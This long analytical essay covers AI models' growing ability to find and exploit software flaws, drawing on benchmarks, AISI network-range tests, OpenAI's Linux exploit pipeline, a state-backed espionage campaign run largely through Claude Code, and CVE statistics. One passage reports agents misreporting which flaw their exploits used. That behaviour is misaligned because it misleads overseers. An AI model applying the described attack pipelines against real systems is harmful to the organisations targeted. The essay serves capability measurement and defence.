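The two companies graded answers differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Opus 4.6 pointed to the wrong function in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tries, which would count as failures even under lenient grading. Making the same model read one piece at a time apparently took it from never finding the flaw to finding it every time. That supports AISLE's view of scaffolds, but GPT-5.4 failed with the same scaffold, which supports Anthropic's view of models. Both companies started from a file they knew to be faulty, so neither tested a search of the whole operating system.

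AISLE ran such a search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A deliberately simple scanner sent roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code, one by one, to the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5.4. For each file, the model wrote a short briefing, looked for flaws and then tried to reject its own findings. It couldn't run the program or decide where to look next.

After ten hours, hundreds of candidates remained. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The model fees for this work, a similar scan of OpenBSD and various tests came to less than $100 in total.

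This is the purest test of breadth so far. A model too weak to follow formatting instructions found old bugs in important code because it read everything. However, the $100 excludes people's time, and AISLE had put its knowledge of memory errors into the prompts. Fort also expected the scanner to miss complex logic bugs and most of AISLE's own OpenSSL finds. Among known flaws, the scanner rediscovered the FreeBSD one but not the subtler OpenBSD one.

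The programmer known as antirez explained why more attempts may not close that gap. Repeated runs of one model explore different paths through the code, but eventually there are no new paths to explore, and the model's intelligence then limits what it can find. When antirez tried GPT-OSS-120b on the OpenBSD flaw, it listed suspicious details without understanding how they combined. He added that a somewhat stronger model may appear to do worse, because it no longer invents problems but still can't find the real one.

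Vidoc Security's three successes with Opus 4.6 suggest that the necessary level was lower than antirez thought. His general point still fits the evidence, because GPT-5.4 may not have reached that level on this flaw.

A wide search can succeed even without the strongest models if it looks for familiar mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, monitored more than 127,000 code repositories with a pipeline that compares functions against a database of known flaws. Functions that don't match go to other models, the last of which debate whether there is a flaw. By March 2026 developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the pipeline's finds. The researchers credit splitting the work among models, since their first attempt, a single specially trained model, had produced too many false alarms. They rated 91% of the flaws as fairly easy to exploit once known.

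Fort later claimed that AISLE had matched Anthropic on FreeBSD, which Anthropic had used as a showcase. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three FreeBSD CVE records for each company in the same release cycle, after the showcased flaws were fixed. The equal counts don't show which company's discoveries were harder to make.

### Flaws that do not crash anything

Most of these searches looked for memory errors. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, rarely set off an automatic check. Suppose the photo site promises that blocked users can't see a member's pictures, but its programmer applied the rule only to new pictures. To notice the mistake, someone has to work out what the site was supposed to do.

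Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using models to find logic bugs, of which the simplest worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that researchers collected 21 known bugs from SQLite and three libraries that handle images or compressed data. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unrepaired code and had three runs per bug with each method. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and an input counted if the repaired and unrepaired programs responded to it differently.

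| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Trying to prove the code correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | 0 | 2 confirmed (13 suspected) |

The model could have received credit for triggering a bug by luck, but fuzzing is better suited to finding bugs that way, and fuzzing found nothing from the code alone. The right-hand column shows that the model could find nearly every violation once the researchers stated the rule. It missed about half from the code alone, so the difficulty lay in working out which unwritten rule mattered. The model had some of this ability, which is close to what people mean by a hacker's intuition.

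Newer models found more of the 21 bugs with the same method and number of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. As in the crash comparison, the number of attempts doesn't explain the improvement. The bugs were public and may have been in some newer models' training data. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code.

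The researchers also found new bugs in macOS, in Caliptra (a security component for computer chips), in the Linux component that decides which small programs may safely run inside the kernel, and in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers asked Claude to prove that code following Rust's safety rules is safe, and that it returned dozens of counterexamples, one of which exposed a bug more than seven years old. A failed proof shows exactly which assumption is false, so the method can expose a bug without anyone guessing where it is.

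Anthropic had used proofs on a larger scale that October. Its paper *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs once took experts years of work.

None of this work quite meets the definition of insight, because people had already found the 21 test bugs, and reading code closely or trying to prove it correct are old techniques. The models contributed the ability to apply these techniques persistently to code whose rules nobody had written down. That takes more than matching code against a list of known mistakes, so wide search alone is a poor explanation for these finds.

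### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Both companies found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, which issued a warning on 2 December.

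Unlike every flaw described so far, these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Heartbleed was a mistake in a program that handled encryption, but the encryption itself was sound. Here, a program can implement the method correctly and still be exposed. One extra check can't fix such a weakness, so the program has to switch to a different method. The companies say that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

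The discovery of weaknesses in cryptographic methods is the best candidate yet for insight. Patient searching of neglected code is an unlikely explanation, because widely used cryptographic methods are short, public and well known, and are trusted because they have withstood years of attacks by specialists. If experts had studied the affected methods closely, finding a weakness probably took a line of reasoning that they had missed.

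But the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders can't tell whether the flaws affect some of the most studied mathematics or a less popular method still in use. Nor can they tell how serious the flaws are, since a result may break a method outright or only make an attack somewhat easier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts a notice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which called the discoveries a "significant threat", with a joint statement by three agencies, including the NSA, which found no immediate and widespread threat.

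The missing methods matter most for judging insight. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a model had a new idea or combined published techniques that nobody had thought to try together, whether it succeeded on its third attempt or its hundred-thousandth, or whether researchers suggested the approach and used the model for calculations or just typed a one-line request and waited. A new idea, an early success or an approach suggested by researchers would each be strong evidence against explaining the result by repeated attempts, though in the last case the researchers would deserve some of the credit.

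Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that the results were not a fluke. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, models of that strength can probably find them fairly reliably, and other laboratories may soon do so too. If they found different ones, more may remain.

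## Tests of exploits and multi-stage attacks

Using a flaw can involve two tasks that people often treat as one: writing an exploit and moving an attack from machine to machine through a network. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so each needs its own tests.

### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them. When researchers asked the model to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts.

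The target imitated the Firefox process that handles web pages, but it lacked the process sandbox, which stops a hijacked page from reaching the rest of the computer, and the browser's other layers of defence. An attacker who used one of these exploits on a real copy of Firefox would still have had to get through those defences. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in the next version.

Both models faced the same weakened target, so the missing defences don't explain the difference between them. More attempts would not have closed the gap cheaply either. If the two models had the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. Even at a fifth of the price, Opus 4.6 would probably have produced only about ten exploits for the same money. Opus 4.6 would have needed tens of thousands of attempts to reach 181, and its successes might all have come from the same one or two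 easy flaws. (Mythos Preview's total may include repeats too, because it counts exploits, not flaws.)

Mythos Preview also wrote exploits for systems with all their defences turned on. One browser attack combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. On Linux, the model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. In another test, the researchers gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of these, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published exploits, so it may have relied partly on recall for some of the known flaws.

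The model found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans led to no working remote exploit because of the kernel's layered defences. Thomas Ptacek's friend had predicted that such defences would keep exploits difficult after flaws became easy to find, and this was true for this target in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make exploits tedious to write to lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain important.

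### Exploit tests with the flaw supplied

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two new tests. Both tests supply the flaw, so a model's score depends only on how well it exploits that flaw.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, created ExploitBench from 41 fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. A model receives the vulnerable engine and the patch that fixed it. Automatic checks then record how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code in the engine's process. Running arbitrary code there requires escaping V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a page's objects. Each model gets six runs per flaw, and in half of them the scaffold adds reminders to keep going or wrap up.

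ExploitGym, from a group of universities, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. A model has two hours per flaw, and in the standard version the optional defences are off. Sometimes a model exploits a different flaw from the one it was given, which the test counts separately.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control of the engine's process | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
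| ExploitGym: success through the assigned flaw | 15 of 898 (2%) | 157 of 898 (17%) |
| ExploitGym: success through any flaw | 36 of 898 (4%) | 226 of 898 (25%) |

All the models in ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but they differed in how far they got afterwards. In 246 attempts, six on each of 41 flaws, no model except Mythos Preview gained full control. One other model on the public scoreboard did so for two flaws, using a private scaffold. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that triggering such flaws was already fairly common. The best system tested, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, triggered 58% of 344 known flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel.

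Even Mythos Preview failed to exploit about five of every six flaws in ExploitGym, although the optional defences were off. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit, and others may take more than two hours.

In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited one flaw using a plan that nobody had published. Its exploit worked almost every time, while the public ones were unreliable. The model had apparently come up with the plan independently, but Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had already discussed it privately and dismissed it as too complex. Carrying out the plan therefore mattered at least as much as the insight behind it.

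Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The models had to both find and exploit the flaw in each of 12 contracts, with eight tries per contract. Thieves had robbed all 12 after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

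### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce working exploits for 948 previously unknown flaws in the latest Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user root access. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, puts the cost at $1.2 million. The exploits work only for someone who already has an account or a running program on the machine, so they don't show that the model could have broken in from outside.

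Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that one group of agents first picked the 7% of the kernel that was relevant to security and that an ordinary user could reach. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 (75%) in 30 hours. The last group attacked the most promising flaws on machines with a normal desktop system's protections switched on, and wrote 1,169 root exploits. OpenAI grouped the duplicates and found that these exploits used 948 distinct flaws.

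That comes to about $1,280 per flaw, including the cost of finding it and writing a patch. In April, Mythos Preview had produced nearly a dozen exploits of this general kind. The two efforts differed in size, so the difference in totals doesn't measure how much the models had improved, but it does show that success was no longer limited to a few hand-picked cases.

In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but 20 of them reached root through a different, unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Those 20 worked as attacks but would have been misleading evidence that the assigned flaws were serious, so OpenAI added an independent check of the agents' reports.

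A sample of 166 exploits contained ten techniques that neither OpenAI's researchers nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. This is stronger evidence of originality than anything in the searches of ordinary software, because a model can't copy a technique that nobody has written down. But OpenAI has kept the details private, so others can't judge whether the techniques are new ideas or small changes to old ones. The techniques were also for using flaws rather than finding them, and the other exploits in the sample may have worked just as well without these techniques.

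### How much repetition helped with exploits

OpenAI's run supports Heelan's prediction that repeated attempts would work well for writing exploits. Its agents went through thousands of possible flaws, abandoned many and kept the exploits that worked.

But repeated attempts at exploitation did little until better models raised the chance of success per attempt from almost nothing to a useful level, which models had reached earlier in finding flaws. Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded in several hundred attempts on Firefox and never in 246 on V8, and Mythos Preview produced no successful remote attacks on Linux in several thousand scans. The later improvements came from newer models, and OpenAI reports that stronger models also found more flaws when used in its Linux pipeline.

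### Networks that models couldn't cross alone in 2025

Models in 2025 also struggled to attack whole networks. *Incalmo* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, built 40 simulated networks in which the attacker had to pass through several machines to reach valuable data, as in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Leading models largely failed, even with the best techniques then available for guiding them.

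The researchers then put a layer of software, also called Incalmo, between the model and the network. The model chose the next step in broad terms, such as moving to another machine, and the software turned that choice into exact commands. With this software, the model reached important data in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

With the same software to help them, small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks. The software thus mattered more than the size of the model, and unaided models had probably failed mainly because they couldn't turn a sensible plan into correct commands. People had built their own expertise into the software, much as XBOW's staff had built theirs into its choice of targets. By 2025 a cheap model could carry out a multi-stage attack if an expert had first built most of the tools it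 needed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far the models could get without such machinery. It used ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The first, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps and starts with the model already inside the network. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial equipment.

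AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. The best single run by any model, with a larger budget, reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, no model got past three of the seven steps. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also failed on this range, without getting past the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. We therefore learn little from their failures about whether they could handle the equipment itself.

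### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Real attackers were already using models under human direction in 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, describes an operation that the company detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

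Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers built a framework that split each operation into tasks and connected the model to common hacking tools. People picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. They approved the move from looking around a network to exploiting it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of which data to take.

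Claude also made mistakes that a careful human attacker would be less likely to make. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not its difficulty. Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second, so it would have done most of the work by volume even if every attack had depended on a few human decisions. The account came from the company whose model the attackers had used, and it didn't include the technical traces outsiders would have needed to check it.

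The campaign still fits the evidence from the tests. Like the Incalmo researchers, the attackers supplied structure that the model lacked. They also chose many targets and accepted failure at most of them. Concern about real systems continued into July 2026, when a security incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Complete intrusions in 2026

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

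If the steps were independent, a model that finishes a 32-step attack 30% of the time would get each step right about 96% of the time, counting any retries. To finish 60% of the time, it would need about 98% per step. A gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the rate of complete attacks.

Persistence also helped. AISI let each attempt on these ranges use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefited most from extra tokens. When they get stuck, they can use the extra time to recover and try another route, while older models tend to stay stuck. The effects of skill and persistence are therefore hard to separate.

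The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these were about seven months behind the leading closed models on the ranges, compared with about four months on shorter security tasks. The larger gap on the ranges fits the theory that chained attacks are harder, but AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether the open models lacked hacking skill or lost track of long plans.

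The Last Ones was a weakly defended network whose designers had deliberately left a route through it. *AISI's Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and represents the office network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

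AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. It might still fail sometimes, but that result would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%.

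The Astra models needed only one attempt each time, so the number of attempts doesn't explain these results. AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it couldn't complete the range. Still, more repetition doesn't normally bring a change nearly as sharp as this one, from never succeeding to succeeding every time between one model and its successor.

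AISI also saw the Astra models form and test theories about the network and build or repair their own tools. It called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its ranges before. Some of that work may have been ordinary trial and error within a single long run. But the designers had left no route to discover, and experts had reviewed the network for weaknesses, so following familiar steps would probably not have been enough.

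AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what these models will do, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network. AISI plans to test separately whether the models can break in from outside.

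### Security teams that fight back

None of these ranges had a security team to watch for intruders, investigate alarms or disconnect machines. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic security controls. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

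This omission matters because, in the chain formula, defenders who notice failures take away the attacker's retries. An agent that forms theories and tests them on a live network makes many failed attempts, and on Zero Energy those only took time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, so a security team would have had most of a day to notice it. A good team might stop nearly every such attack, but a company with no overnight monitoring might stop very few. An attacker could also tell the model to move slowly and quietly, which AISI's tests didn't measure.

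In one experiment, AISI had models look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing platform, a real system rather than a range. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data by combining five steps. Finding it cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This shows that models can find multi-stage attacks outside purpose-built networks, though finding a path with the owner's permission is easier than exploiting it without.

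Single targets with strong defences also remained difficult, even for GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in mobile systems. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, called elite.

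A whole network can therefore be easier to attack than one well-built device, even when the attack takes more steps. A network has many machines, and a flaw in any of them may give the attacker a way forward. A phone or browser offers fewer options, and some of the world's best engineers have spent years fixing its flaws.

### When finding and attacking were furthest apart

The first public success at a multi-stage attack by AI came about a year and a half after the first at finding a vulnerability. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw in October 2024, and AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026. Exploits are harder to date because their difficulty depends so much on the target. Heelan's agents were already getting past several defences in January 2026, on a much smaller program than a browser, but AI systems' exploits for fully defended browsers did not become public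 until that April.

The gap between what a single model could find and what it could exploit was widest in February and March 2026. Opus 4.6 was finding serious flaws in some of the world's most carefully tested software, but it almost never turned the Firefox flaws into exploits, and its average run on The Last Ones with the smaller budget got less than a third of the way through. Models in earlier years had also been poor at attacking, but they had found far fewer flaws.

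The gap then narrowed within weeks. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, and by a far larger margin at exploiting them. It also completed the simulated intrusion. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that faster trend. These tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, and many of the human completion times are expert estimates, so the doubling times are approximate.

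The theory predicted that attacks on networks would lag behind exploits, but Mythos Preview reached both milestones at about the same time. This is probably because the simulated networks had no defenders, so a model could retry a failed step almost as freely as on its own copy of a browser. AISI's results therefore don't contradict the prediction for networks with active defenders.

By December 2026 models could reliably get through a well-designed network that nobody was guarding. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells organisations that this progress changes the risks they face. It was still unknown whether a model could do the same from outside the network against an alert security team. Models may still lag at this, but no public test had measured it.

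## What public vulnerability records show

To measure how far AI systems have changed the search for software flaws, Lbath and colleagues analysed the 304,028 CVE records that appeared between 2018 and the end of October 2026. Contests and laboratory searches show only what the systems can find. Each CVE record identifies the organisation that issued it, and many also give the type of flaw, a severity score and the name of a finder. To study timing, the researchers added advisories from disclosure programmes, collections of public exploits and the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

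The study's main limitation is that few records name the tool that found the vulnerability. Only about 2,600 records could be linked to an AI system, either by their credits or by lists from AI laboratories and vendors. These made up 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026, but AI's actual share is certainly higher. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that the project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. The records can therefore show when a change happened, but not how much of it AI caused.

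### More records, and more severe ones

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (to October) |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |

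The monthly count of public vulnerability records almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, and that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that month that the surge in fixes had peaked.

The number of records rose for every class of vulnerability, as we would expect from wide search. A new trick for finding one kind of flaw would have raised the count for that kind alone. The growth was less even across the organisations that issue the records. About a third of the largest issuers had no increase, and six (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two thirds of the total rise.

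The number of software makers' records about their own products rose 2.8-fold, after rising at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. The makers could always read their own code, so access to the code can't explain the jump. They had probably lacked enough skilled people to read all of it, which supports the Ptaceks' view that many flaws had remained for lack of attention. But better models would have had the same effect, and the records can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

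Breadth is a weaker explanation for the rise in severity. Searchers who move into neglected code and report everything they find should find minor flaws at least as fast as serious ones, as XBOW did when its volume grew. But the share of vulnerabilities rated critical or high (7 or more on the standard ten-point scale) went up. Part of this rise came before AI's success. When Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers fixed, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, before it jumped to 57% in July to October 2026. The jump might come from better models, or from people aiming them at more important software.

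From July to October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, since the share of old flaws among those with a known age grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of the others. A ten-year-old flaw may have survived because nobody read the code, which would support the case for wide search, or because experts read it and missed the problem, and the records don't show which. There is no sign in them so far that the supply of old flaws is running out, which is some evidence that flaws were plentiful.

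### Thousands of new finders

The list of finders is a better test of whether finding vulnerabilities still requires rare talent. From January to October 2026, the records credited 2.6 times as many different finders as a year earlier, while the number of records grew 2.1 times. The average finder was credited on about a fifth fewer records, so the growth came from more people finding vulnerabilities rather than from established finders reporting more each.

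Newcomers' share of the credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, as if the field were closing to people without an established reputation. In 2026 it rose from 51% to 70%. Cheap, repeated AI searches were already possible in 2025, when XBOW topped its ranking, but newcomers' share rose only when much stronger models became available to the public in 2026.

These counts are imperfect. Only 43% of the 2026 records credit anyone. Any name in a credit counts as a finder, so a new company or an experienced researcher using a new pseudonym counts as a first-timer. The number of different finders is a safer measure than the share of credits, because one new company with hundreds of finds could receive a large share. Despite these weaknesses, 6,000 additional names in a year are hard to explain if each finder needed years of training.

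One of those newcomers was Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how he found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. He didn't want to examine abandoned software that nobody used, or Linux, which thousands of researchers already study. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested an active, trusted program complicated enough for a mistake to go unnoticed, and pointed him to plugins that manage files on WordPress sites. Otto chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 installations and lets administrators edit and run code on their web server.

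Following the model's instructions, Otto searched the plugin's code for a particular label before he understood what it meant. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery. On the photo-sharing site, such a flaw might let a malicious web page make a logged-in administrator's browser delete an album without the administrator knowing. WordPress programmers can guard against this with a token that helps check where a request came from. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE record.

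Otto doubted that the flaw would matter much, and reporters who try this and find nothing are less likely to write about it. Still, the case isn't a very good example of wide or persistent search. Otto spent an afternoon's work on one plugin. He didn't know where to look or what a mistake would look like, and the models supplied that knowledge. The search becomes wide only when many people do the same. If thousands of beginners each pick a different plugin, together they search very widely without anyone having planned it.

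The number of newcomers is also weak evidence about whether the models have insight. It shows that people no longer need much insight of their own to find vulnerabilities, which would be true whether the models were matching familiar patterns or having original ideas.

### Are AI's finds shallow?

If AI systems mostly found easy flaws that experts had ignored, those flaws might also be less dangerous. Two analyses of public records tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

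Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked at flaws that an AI system had probably found. Half of them, compared with 26% of other flaws, allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a machine from elsewhere (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google also rated 58% of the AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. However, Lbath and colleagues found that records naming an AI system were rated critical or high about as often as other records from the same issuers.

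Both results can be right, because they compare AI's finds with different things. Suppose half the flaws in server software and a tenth of those in website plugins allow remote code execution, no matter who finds them. If 90% of AI's finds are in server software and the rest are in plugins, 46% of them will allow it. If only 30% of other people's finds are in server software and the rest are in plugins, 22% of theirs will. AI's finds would then look about twice as dangerous overall, even though they were no more dangerous than anyone else's in the same kind of software. Lbath and colleagues removed much of this difference in targets by comparing records from the same issuers.

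Google similarly thinks the pattern largely reflects researchers pointing agents at critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans. This is evidence against broad search as the explanation for these particular finds, but they may not be typical. Records that name an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, and companies that advertise their AI have good reason to aim it at important software. Google also says public data undercounts AI's finds.

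The two analyses also measure different things. A flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine can get a high severity score without allowing remote code execution. Google uses its own ratings, which are much stricter than the standard scale. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures Google rated high risk rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August but still made up only 3% of the total. Medium and low ratings together cover 97% of the flaws in both the AI group and the other group, so the AI finds stood out in the middle of Google's scale rather than at the top.

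So the flaws AI finds can be serious. Hacktron AI's system autonomously discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. But severity doesn't measure how hard a flaw was to find. Heartbleed, for example, was a missing length check, and it exposed a large part of the web.

### From invented flaws to too many real ones at curl

The catalogue includes only accepted reports. The people who receive reports also see the bad ones, and curl's developers have described theirs in unusual detail.

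In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written reports. Typical slop described nonexistent functions and crashes that had never happened. By early July, only about 5% of all 2025 submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. By January 2026, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But curl was still receiving bad reports, with seven submissions within sixteen hours at one point (IT Pro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*), and it stopped paying bounties on 1 February.

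Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that when curl returned to HackerOne in March, the reports were more numerous and much better. By May, more than one arrived per day, up from about two a week in the first half of 2025, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In his *Daniel's week* letter of October 24, 2026, Stenberg reported about ten a day during one bad stretch.

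The end of the bounty probably discouraged people who had been sending junk for money, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived afterward. Better models are a more likely cause. The change came within weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and Thacker and JD noticed a similar jump in their own system with that generation of models. Stenberg says AI tools now often produce a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job.

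In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says the new tools are better than the old ones at examining code without building it, following it into other libraries, comparing it with its comments and with the communication protocols it should obey, and spotting broken patterns. Most of these tasks involve reading carefully and drawing on a lot of stored knowledge. Stenberg also notes that several people often run the same tools and report the same finding, as the theory predicts for searchers who share a model.

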